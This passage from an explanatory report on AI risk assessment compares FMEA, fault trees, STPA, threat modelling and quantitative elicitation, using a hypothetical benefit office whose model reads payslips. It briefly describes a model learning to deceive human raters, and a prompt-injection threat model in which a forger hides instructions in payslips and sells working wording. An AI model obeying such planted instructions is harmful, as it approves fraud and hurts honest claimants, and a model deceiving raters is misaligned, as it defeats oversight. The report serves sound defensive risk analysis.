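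The difference matters most when assessors multiply failure rates. Suppose the model misreads one payslip in 100, so the office has a second copy check each reading. If the errors were random and independent, both copies would misread the same payslip once in 10,000, or about 4 times in 40,000 claims with one payslip each. But a layout that confuses one copy will probably confuse the other, so the true figure could be close to 400.

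Touzet and colleagues nevertheless apply these methods to AI. In one of their examples, the "part" is the training meant to make a model behave well, and it fails when the model learns to deceive its human raters because the training rewards answers that fool them. This failure is not random. They use FMEA and fault trees mainly to lay out causes and effects, and they agree that nobody can show a system to be safe by adding up the failure rates of its components. To quantify risk, they recommend methods that account for one event making another more likely.

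The "and" and "or" gates in a fault tree work as well for systematic failures as for random ones. For example, "the model misreads irregular income" can be an event in the tree, as long as nobody assumes that it happens equally often for all claimants.

This reply is weaker for FMEA, because Khlaaf also objects that FMEA covers only defects in components, while many AI harms emerge from the way components, people and institutions interact. Khlaaf recommends STPA for these interactions, as one technique within a broader assessment. The office can list the parts around its model for an FMEA, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that the model itself has no clearly separate parts to list.

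### Does STPA find more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees in a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in it. They had two hours per task to list safety requirements for the software, such as keeping the doors shut while the train is moving.

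| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but still had the highest result per hour, at about 23 percentage points, compared with 21 for FMEA and 16 for fault trees. The STPA groups also needed nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time.

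The result is weaker evidence for STPA than it looks. The figures in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner pooled the three methods' lists without removing duplicates. If so, 44% is STPA's share of all the requirements the students wrote down, and a method could score well by producing many minor ones. The types in the second column come partly from a scheme in Leveson's own book, which may favour STPA, her method. The study also had only nine group reports, three for each method, from students with little experience of safety analysis.

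Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied both STPA and the aviation industry's standard process to an aircraft's wheel brakes. With STPA, they found hazards that the standard process had missed, especially ones involving software, human behaviour and operations. This is what one would expect from the benefit office example, but the evidence is weak because Leveson invented STPA.

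There is less evidence for AI systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI and concludes that assessors can use it to detect possible sources of harm in both the development and operation of a system. The paper doesn't show that they would detect more than with another method. Mylius applied STPA to an AI company's internal use of a language-model agent and found several ways each instruction could become unsafe. Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured methods may miss, and suggests using it to check and complement developers' existing tests. But this was one author's demonstration on one scenario, so it can't show how much a second analyst would find, or what a good FMEA would have found in the same time.

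Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time analysing the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google judged in hindsight that finding them at the start would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. The pilot wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a full analysis takes months, which is more time than most benefit offices could spare. The office could start with its most serious loss and analyse only the instructions connected with wrongful refusals.

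### Deliberate misuse

A fault tree can include an attack as one of its events, but attackers, unlike faulty parts, can learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where the first 100 failed attempts help the attacker design the next one. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time in a test may therefore succeed much more often later.

Threat modelling is the usual name for building scenarios around someone who intends harm. Assessors consider who might attack, what they want, what they can reach, which steps they would take and where somebody could stop them. Assessors can draw ideas from catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which lists tactics for attacking AI systems.

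In the benefit office, a forger might want approvals for invented claimants but only be able to reach the model by uploading documents. The forger could hide instructions in a batch of payslips, wording them slightly differently in each, and see which claims go through. The office might stop this by removing text that a human reader can't see, or by noticing that many claims come from one bank account. If it does neither, the forger could sell the successful wording to other people, who could use the same weakness to file hundreds of false claims.

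Khlaaf warns against using threat modelling as the main way to find harms. Security specialists try to protect a system from outside threats, so they can miss the harm the system itself does, which safety engineers try to prevent. A security team might make the payslip upload almost impossible to attack but never consider an honest claimant whose wages the model misreads. Khlaaf would treat threats as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment.

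### Asking the people affected

Some harms are not recorded in the office's systems. Suppose a claimant hears that a neighbour lost benefits after one good week at work, and starts turning down extra shifts. The household is poorer, but the model has made no error in this claimant's case and the claimant has no refusal to appeal. A group of shift workers might mention this harm early in a discussion, but an engineer studying the software is unlikely to think of it.

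The international guidance on AI risk that Ziosi and colleagues review recommends usability studies, interviews with experts and reports of incidents in similar systems to find hazards. Incident databases are useful for ideas, but many depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most common or most serious ones.

The office could run its interviews using the structured what-if technique, in which a group works through prompts such as "timing" and "amount". Claimants might be asked "What if your payslip comes a week late?" or "What if your employer pays you twice in one month?", which are easier to answer than "What are the risks of AI?"

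The office can easily find people who appealed, because it has their letters, but the worst outcome in the event tree was for people who never appealed. To include them, the office could invite a random sample of everyone it refused last year, pay them for their time and ask the housing charity to help reach those who don't reply. A few interviews can identify harms to measure, but they can't establish how common those harms are.

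### From capabilities to pathways of harm

A developer of a general-purpose model has a harder job than the benefit office because the developer has no single process to examine and no short list of harms to start from. Ziosi and colleagues note that many developers focus their safety frameworks on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and examine less systematically what the model can access and where people use it.

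Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover all of this by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, an approach from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors start with the system's capabilities (such as planning), its knowledge of particular fields (such as biochemistry) and its "affordances", meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings through which it can act (such as internet access). A fourth category covers the areas of life that harm could affect, including people's health, incomes and privacy.

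To find hazards, the assessors then imagine one feature at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and consider what harm becomes possible. They also look at what the system might do badly and what it might do too well. In the benefit office, the model might misread a payslip, or it might write refusal letters so convincing that people with good grounds for an appeal give up. Assessors also examine pairs of features. An office tool that follows instructions is fairly harmless on its own, but if it also reads documents from strangers, it may follow instructions written in them.

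From each hazard, they trace a pathway with six elements. For the hidden instruction, it might look like this:

| Element | In the benefit office |
|---|---|
| Feature of the system | The model reads documents that claimants upload |
| First hazard | It follows an instruction hidden in a payslip |
| Intermediate steps | It drafts an approval, and a caseworker signs it |
| Way the harm spreads or grows | Forgers sell the wording to others |
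| Final hazard | The office stops all payments while it investigates |
| Area of life harmed | Honest claimants' incomes |

The assessors can also build pathways backward from a harm. If they start from honest claimants going unpaid, they may find other causes, such as a supplier update that stops the system working the day before payments are due. They then rate the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands.

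This method can produce far too many scenarios to assess. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and assessors must still consider how each could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, that combinations multiply quickly, and that a deep assessment may cost more than a small organisation can afford. They therefore propose sampling. Assessors choose in advance how detailed the assessment will be, from a quick look at broad groups of features to a close study of single features and their interactions. For groups of three or more features, the team suggests drawing on known threats and assessors' own ideas instead of working through every combination.

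They also prefer breadth to depth, because they care more about asking the right question than about how good the answer is. This is reasonable when a developer doesn't yet know where the danger lies. It makes less sense for the benefit office, which already has a good idea of where it lies and would learn more by studying payslips closely.

The framework has not yet had the kind of test that STPA has. Experts who reviewed it liked how it breaks down complicated scenarios, but the workbook was only in early user testing when the paper appeared. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that ready-made categories and examples may make assessors overlook anything that doesn't resemble them.

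### Choosing which scenarios to study

Suppose the benefit office has 140 scenarios and time to analyse 12. It can start by merging those that follow the same steps and need the same safeguard. For example, it could merge the scenarios about misreading shift pay, tips, back pay and wage advances into "the model misreads income that varies". Scenarios about payslips in another language should stay separate, because they need a different safeguard.

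The assessors can then study one scenario from each group in detail, but their estimate of likelihood has to cover the whole group. If they study shift pay and estimate only how often the model misreads it, the assessment leaves out tips, back pay and advances.

To rank the groups, they might multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, a method borrowed from FMEA. On scales from 1 to 10, a wrong telephone number on the refusal letter might get 2 × 8 × 5 = 80. A fault that stops every payment for two months might get 10 × 1 × 6 = 60, and so rank below the telephone number. The office should therefore keep any scenario with extreme or irreversible harm, whatever its score. Touzet and colleagues warn that assessors who are short of time tend to underestimate catastrophic outcomes in particular.

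Fault trees can also help analysts choose which scenarios to study first. A harm that needs only two events usually deserves attention before one that needs five, unless those two are extremely rare. Some events appear in many trees. If 60 of the 140 scenarios include a caseworker signing an unchecked draft, studying that step carefully will improve the analysis of all 60.

A set of scenarios chosen only by rank could consist of 12 versions of the same misreading. The assessors should check that the set includes each group of people named in the scope, at least one deliberate attack, and at least one case in which everything works as designed and someone still gets hurt. As with the scope, they should record what they left out and why.

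To estimate how many hazards it has missed, the office could have two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, for a total of 50 different hazards. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 may be about half of all that exist. That would make the total about 60, with about 10 still unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because hazards that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other as well.

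## How are likelihood and severity estimated?

After choosing its 12 scenarios, the benefit office has to estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. Touzet and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Qualitative estimates use words such as "unlikely" and "serious". Semi-quantitative estimates attach scores or number ranges to these words. Quantitative estimates use measurements and statistics. The more precise methods take longer and need more evidence, and people disagree about how much to trust the results.

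### Risk matrices

The Australian screening tool's grid of likelihoods and consequences is a risk matrix. Touzet and colleagues note that the UK's National Risk Register also uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. A matrix is quick, and people with no training in statistics can fill it in.

A risk matrix can also hide large changes in likelihood. The pilot version of the Australian matrix rates a moderate harm as medium whether it is unlikely, possible or likely. The office could spend a year making rent arrears much rarer and still get the same rating.

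A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix divides probability at 10% a year and loss at $1 million. Risks above both lines rate high, and risks above only one rate medium. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million then rates high and a 90% chance of losing $900,000 rates medium, though the average yearly loss is $121,000 for the first and $810,000 for the second.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described these faults in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He showed that matrices do worst when the likely harms are small and the unlikely ones are large, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The harms from many systems follow this pattern, including the office's, where small mistakes happen daily and a failure that stops every payment might never happen.

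Officers may also use the same word differently, with one using "unlikely" for a 5% chance and another for 30%. Units matter as well, since an error in one claim in 10,000 sounds rare but would happen about four times a year in this office. Printing a number and a unit beside each word helps with these problems, but the matrix can still put risks in the wrong order. It is good enough for deciding which risks need a closer look, but not for choosing between two mitigations.

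### Bands that cover a factor of ten

Wisakanto and colleagues use wide numerical bands because they think precise probabilities would be false precision for harms without precedent. Most of their likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100. Severity has six levels, which they define by deaths, money, lost jobs and other measures:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | One of their examples |
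|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| Severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The money scale appears to contain a misprint, so anyone using it should check it first. Most of the levels work out at $10 million per death, but the fourth starts at $40 billion, when that pattern would give $400 billion.

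To estimate a scenario's likelihood, assessors break it into steps. The simplest version has three:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The second and third terms are each conditional on the previous step having happened. For the instruction hidden in a payslip, the office might estimate a 60% chance that the model would follow such an instruction, a 20% chance that somebody then tries it within a year, and a 10% chance that the fraud then grows large enough to stop payments. The product is 1.2%, which is in the band from one in 100 to one in 10. If the second figure were 10%, the product would be 0.6% and the scenario would drop a band.

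Test results can support the estimates for individual steps. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. Assessors can use that rate as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembles real use. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate as the final score. This guards against optimism, but it can let one overly cautious member determine the score.

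Finally, a table converts each pair of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Like the matrix, this table can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A one-in-50 chance of 50 deaths gets level 5, while a one-in-20,000 chance of 3 million deaths gets level 4, even though the average number of deaths is 1 in the first case and 150 in the second. Readers therefore need the likelihood and severity bands, which the method also records, as well as the combined level.

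The bands suit large societal harms better than the benefit office's main problem. The lowest severity level starts at one death, $10 million in damage or 300 people out of work for a year. A few dozen households in arrears would fall below that, so the office needs to measure severity by counting households.

### Counting the households

Suppose that 4,000 of the office's 40,000 yearly claims involve irregular income. With invented figures for each step, the arrears scenario looks like this:

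| Step | Estimate | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with irregular income | 4,000 a year | 4,000 |
| The model drafts a wrongful refusal | 3% | 120 |
| The caseworker misses the mistake | 40% | 48 |
| Nobody corrects it before the household falls into arrears | 50% | 24 |

The result is 24 households a year. For the baseline, suppose caseworkers writing their own decisions wrongly refuse 1% of these claims, and half of those refusals again go uncorrected until the household is in arrears. That gives 4,000 × 1% × 50% = 20 households a year, so the model would add 4.

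The last step is the same in both calculations, so if its true figure were 30% instead of 50%, both totals would fall but the new system would still do worse than the old one. The comparison depends on the other two steps. The new system does better only if the error rate multiplied by the miss rate is below 1%. With a 3% error rate, caseworkers would have to miss fewer than a third of the mistakes.

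Severity needs its own estimate because the 24 households won't all be harmed equally. Perhaps 20 catch up within two months, 3 stay in debt for a year and 1 loses its home. The office should report these numbers separately because an average debt per household wouldn't show the eviction, and a system that caused slightly more arrears but prevented evictions might be better.

### From single numbers to ranges

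The office doesn't know that the error rate will be 3%. Suppose the assessors think it lies between 1% and 8%, and that caseworkers miss between 20% and 70% of the mistakes. The estimate then ranges from 4 households a year, using the two lowest figures, to 112, using the two highest.

That range is too wide if the two rates are unrelated. If the error rate has a one-in-20 chance of being above 8%, and the miss rate has a one-in-20 chance of being above 70%, the chance of both is one in 400. With ten steps, multiplying all the extremes would give a range so wide that the office would learn almost nothing from it.

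Monte Carlo simulation avoids this. A computer picks an error rate at random from the assessors' range, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones. It does the same for the miss rate, multiplies the numbers in the chain and records the result. One draw might be a 2% error rate and a 50% miss rate, which gives 20 households, and the next 5% and 30%, which gives 30. After thousands of draws, the results show how likely each total is.

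If the office is 90% sure of each range, and each rate is as likely to be double its middle value as half of it, the middle 90% of the results run from about 6 to 71 households. The average is about 28, higher than the 24 in the table, because the ranges extend further above their middle values than below them. About 53% of the results are worse than the baseline of 20. The office can't tell from these figures whether the system would help or harm.

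The calculation also assumes that the model's error rate and the caseworkers' miss rate are unrelated, which is probably wrong. A payslip that mixes back pay, tips and an advance is hard for the model to read and hard for a caseworker to check. Suppose half the claims are easy, with a 1% error rate and a 20% miss rate, and half are hard, with 5% and 60%. The averages are still 3% and 40%, but most of the errors are in the hard claims, and caseworkers miss most of those. The missed errors then affect 32 households instead of 24. The office can avoid this mistake by measuring the miss rate only on drafts that contain errors, which would give 53% in this example.

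The rates could also move in opposite directions, because caseworkers who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them. If a low error rate always came with a high miss rate, the range would shrink to between 14 and 32 households. If the two rates always rose and fell together, it would widen to the full 4 to 112.

Ranges also show what to measure first. With the miss rate fixed at 40%, uncertainty about the error rate gives a range of 8 to 64 households. With the error rate fixed at 3%, uncertainty about the miss rate gives a range of 12 to 42. The office should therefore start with the test on 500 old claims. If the model wrongly refuses 15 of them, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 5%, which narrows the first range to 16 to 40 households. The miss rate then adds more uncertainty than the error rate, so the office should test its caseworkers next.

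### Asking experts properly

Some numbers can't come from a test. For example, an office can't run an experiment to find out how many forgers would try hidden instructions next year, so it has to ask people who know about benefit fraud. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting their estimates without letting the most senior or most talkative person decide the answer.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified Delphi study called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give their first answers, discuss them as a group with a facilitator, and then answer again alone. The organisers combine the second set of answers.

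For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value is within that range. A fraud specialist might answer 2, 40, 10 and 80%. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for a 90% range, and the protocol tries to reduce this by letting experts choose their own confidence level.

Assessors have to judge how finely to divide the questions they ask experts. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which step matters most. But experts who estimate one step of a fixed route to harm can't account for routes that nobody has written down, as they could if they estimated the whole outcome. Two experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the same narrow question, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that couldn't happen. Murray and colleagues therefore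 stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it and the different ways AI might affect it have been separated.

### SaferAI's six steps

The paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and sets out a complete quantitative method. A companion study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method has six steps:

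1. **Choose scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and attack. The taxonomies it started from allow 560 combinations, and it kept nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state.
2. **Divide each scenario into parameters.** These are the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Their product is the expected damage per year.
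3. **Estimate the baseline.** The team estimated each parameter for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help, using past incidents and statistics. A specialist reviewed each set of figures.
4. **Choose indicators.** An indicator is something measurable about an AI model that gives evidence about the parameters. The team used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.
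5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts imagine a model that can reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate each parameter for attackers who have it.
6. **Aggregate.** A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers into a range for the yearly damage.

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In a ransomware attack on a small business, attackers have to get into the network, move through it and encrypt the files, among other steps, and each estimate assumes that the previous step worked. Small gains at each step compound. An attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds 33% of the time overall. If AI raised each step to 90%, the attack would succeed 59% of the time.

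In the simulation, the computer takes all the values for one draw from the same expert. Otherwise it might combine one person's view that there are few attackers with another's view that each is very successful, which nobody on the panel believes. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the team uses a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the lowest estimate is 10 attackers, the most likely is 20 and the highest is 90, the average is 30. A higher top estimate therefore raises the expected damage even if the most likely estimate stays the same.

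The ranges cover the experts' uncertainty about the yearly average, but not random variation from year to year. Even if the benefit office knew that its true average was 24 households a year, it could still see 17 one year and 30 the next.

### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI models of late 2025 than without AI, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical model able to solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others it came mainly from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging.

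In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The estimators thought that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average by cutting off the long upper tail. Part of the fall may therefore come from how the estimators expressed uncertainty rather than from any effect of AI on hacking.

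The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. That was enough for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, which required up to 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and reasons for each. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

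The human answers also had problems. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should be less sure and give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third of its baseline value once attackers had AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

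Murray and colleagues tell readers not to base decisions on the exact figures. The calculations assume that defenders change nothing, that attackers can get around any safeguards in the AI model, and that more profitable attacks don't attract more attackers. The first two assumptions raise the estimate and the third lowers it, so it is unclear whether the total is too high or too low. The team also thinks its method probably understates the rarest and most damaging attacks.

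Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities in a baseline, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but the test involved only one person and three errors, and a reviewer who catches a planted error might still accept an honest estimate that is wrong. Validating the estimates themselves would require comparing predicted damage with actual damage over several years. That is hard because there is little data on harm that AI has caused, and attackers don't publish their failed attempts.

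### Can language models replace the panel?

If simulated experts could replace human ones, an office with no budget for experts could run an elicitation in an afternoon. The cyber study compared its simulated experts with the human panel on the small-business scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied through the chain, and the two groups' estimates of AI's effect on total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

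The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model than for a less capable one, even though the instructions said the more capable one could do everything the other could. Their judgments of some tasks may be more accurate than the official difficulty ranking, but an assessor would still have to investigate each case.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of five simulated experts on questions with known answers. The panels received the benchmark results of several AI hacking systems, with one result held back for them to predict. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. Hiding the names of the systems and benchmarks made the predictions much worse, so the panels were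 using the evidence.

The ranges were much less reliable than the best guesses. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. An office that used such ranges in a simulation would underestimate its uncertainty.

Predicting a missing score from a table of similar scores is also easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware. For questions like the ransomware one, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare simulated panels with human ones. Two human panels in an earlier study had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so agreement with a human panel is weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the first panel, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates and was almost 13 points away.

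In a repeat of the small-business ransomware study, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher counts than the human experts for the more capable AI models, while GPT-5.1's counts were close to the experts'. In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower counts than the experts. The direction of the error seems to depend on the language model, so the office couldn't correct it by adding a standard margin.

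The choice of language model affected the estimates far more than the choice of simulated specialist. After discussion, estimates from different specialists played by the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while estimates from the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.4. Five specialists played by one model therefore provide much less independent opinion than five people. It would be better to use several models and look at their first answers, before discussion makes them more similar.

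Simulated panels have so far been most convincing as a way to find badly written questions. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the amount lost by those who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz noticed this and reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human ones. An office could test its questions this way before paying for any expert's time. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

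### Are the numbers just guesswork?

The usual objection to these estimates is that nobody can know the probability of something that has never happened. An expert who says 0.1% might as easily have said 1% or 0.01%. Multiplying ten such guesses produces a figure that looks like a measurement, and a manager who sees "$40 million a year" in a report may forget that it was calculated from guesses.

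Murray and colleagues reply that words have the same weakness, but it is harder to notice. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If an assessor predicts a tenfold increase and yearly losses hardly change, somebody has to go back and find the mistake.

People can also use numbers to find where they disagree. Suppose a manager at the benefit office expects 12 households a year to fall into arrears and a caseworkers' representative expects 42. Both might call the risk "moderate" and think they agreed. When they compare their figures, they find that both accept the same 3% error rate, but the manager thinks caseworkers will miss 20% of the mistakes and the representative thinks 70%. They can settle this by putting 50 wrong drafts into a training exercise and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

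These replies work well for frequent harms, such as wrongful refusals and ransomware, but less well for catastrophes. Twenty years without a catastrophe would fit a yearly probability of one in 1,000 about as well as one in a million, so a numerical estimate is almost as hard to check as the word "unlikely". Ranges would still reveal disagreement, but there may be no exercise that settles it. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes, precision matters less than the size of the harm and a reasoned case that it could happen, which would mean that the argument behind an estimate deserves more attention than the estimate.

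A "leak" term can allow for routes to harm that an assessment has missed, like Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios not yet thought of. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero to keep their first version simple, so treating their figures as the total risk would underestimate it.

Murray and colleagues suggest using the results for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first. Comparisons are often safer than totals because errors that affect both sides cancel out, as the 50% step did in the benefit office. But some errors affect only one side. The apparent fall in espionage damage came partly from narrow ranges, so a defender who moved money away from countering espionage because of it would have been misled.

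### When to leave the numbers out

Sometimes a written scenario is more useful than an estimate. The SaferAI method measures the change from a baseline, so it doesn't work when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If no amateurs attempt this today, multiplying today's figure still gives zero, however many might try with AI. A scenario can describe what they would need and who could stop them, which the plant's operators can act on.

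Harms that spread slowly through society are also hard to divide into attempts, successes and damage. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for labour market disruption, for example. The benefit office has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it has no baseline for the number of claimants who turn down extra shifts for fear of losing benefits. A clearer letter about how extra earnings affect benefits might help, whether that number is 10 or 200.

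An estimate is also unnecessary when a simple measure would remove the risk. If the office strips hidden text from payslips before the model reads them, it should test that this works, but it doesn't need to estimate how many forgers there are.

The office could therefore use different methods for its 12 scenarios. It would calculate the arrears scenario in full, because it can measure the error and miss rates and the result is close to the baseline. For a failure that stops every payment, it might use a factor-of-ten band and explain why. It would describe the lost shifts in words and state that it has no estimate, so that nobody reads the missing number as zero.

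## How is it decided whether a risk is acceptable?

The benefit office's estimate for the arrears scenario was 24 households a year, compared with 20 under the old procedure. A manager who wants the system could call that a small difference and point out that the number will vary by more than 4 from year to year. A claimants' group could answer that the assessors' range goes up to 112. Neither side is mistaken, and more analysis may not settle the dispute, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

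The office can avoid most of this argument by writing its risk criterion when it sets the scope. Suppose it chose this one:

> The system may go ahead only if it puts no more households into arrears each year than the old procedure does, even at the top of the estimated range.

The office could agree to this rule before anyone knew that the old procedure's figure was 20. It is easier to agree then because nobody can tell whether the rule will help or hurt the project. The assessors also learn from the rule that a good average won't be enough, so they should spend money on narrowing the range.

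A criterion set early can still turn out to be bad. If the office changes it later, it should record the old wording, the reason for the change and who agreed to it. That person should be from outside the project team.

### A limit on the risk itself

In US aviation, each type of catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. An aircraft with 100 possible types of such failure could therefore have a combined rate of one in ten million hours.

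In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) favour limits of this kind for advanced AI wherever the estimates are good enough. Their memo came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A limit on risk is set in terms of harm, which is what people care about, and it lets a developer choose the cheapest mitigations that meet it. The benefit office could compare a second reviewer with emergency payments by working out how many households each would keep out of arrears per dollar.

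It is difficult to show that a system meets the limit. Engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate, by testing alone, that a system fails no more than once per billion hours. In aviation, they can calculate much of the failure rate from the failure rates of parts and their backups, but as Khlaaf pointed out, failures in AI models are not random in the way hardware failures are. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats structured safety arguments as a long-term goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

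A usable limit on risk has to be a number above zero, because nobody can show that a frontier model's risk is zero, but such a limit is much harder to defend in public. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive told the Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out every frontier model, including OpenAI's.

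Even if each company stays within its risk limit, the combined risk can be large. If 20 developers each kept the chance of causing a catastrophe to one in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe a year would be about one in 50. Caputo and colleagues object that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together.

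### A limit on what the model can do

Frontier developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities, which they use as a stand-in for risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model can reach it by finding unknown flaws on its own and building working attacks on well-defended real systems, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

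GPT-6 Astra reached that level, and OpenAI released it in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also says it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The threshold therefore worked as a signal to add safeguards, but somebody still had to judge whether the residual risk was acceptable, because a capability score can't determine that.

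Capability limits are popular for good reasons. A developer can test a model before release, but not the criminals who might use it. Capability tests are also relatively simple, as Caputo and colleagues note, and avoid the uncertainty of estimating likelihood and severity.

The same memo lists several weaknesses. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, because it may have abilities the testers failed to bring out. A model may also have "jagged" abilities, doing badly at most of a subject but extremely well at one dangerous part. And risk can rise while the model stays the same, for example when someone discovers a new way past its safeguards or a skilled group of attackers takes an interest in it. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply information about such groups, since companies are badly placed to collect it.

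The benefit office could also have set a capability limit, such as requiring the model to wrongly refuse no more than 3% of claims with irregular income. A model at exactly 3% would pass, but 12 to 42 households a year could still fall into arrears, depending on the caseworkers.

### A comparison with a baseline

Under the criterion it chose, the office only has to decide whether the new system is at least as good as the old one, not how many affected households would be acceptable in the abstract. This comparison is sensible because rejecting the new system would leave the 20 existing cases in place.

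But the comparison makes the old procedure the standard, even if that procedure was itself unacceptable. If the old procedure harmed 20 households a year, the criterion would approve a system that harmed 19.

Total risk can also rise gradually in the office, as critics warn it does with successive frontier models. Suppose the criterion had allowed "no noticeable increase" over the previous version, and an increase of 2 households a year was too small to notice among normal fluctuations. After ten updates from the supplier, the figure could have risen from 20 to 40, with the office approving each one.

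Keeping the original 20 as the baseline for all later versions would prevent this. The office could go further and lower the baseline whenever a system does better, so that if one version achieved 10, the next would have to match it. But good results would then make the next approval harder to get, which gives managers a reason to measure their successes less carefully. A fixed upper limit alongside the comparison is less ambitious but more practical.

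### Tiers and safety margins in the EU Code

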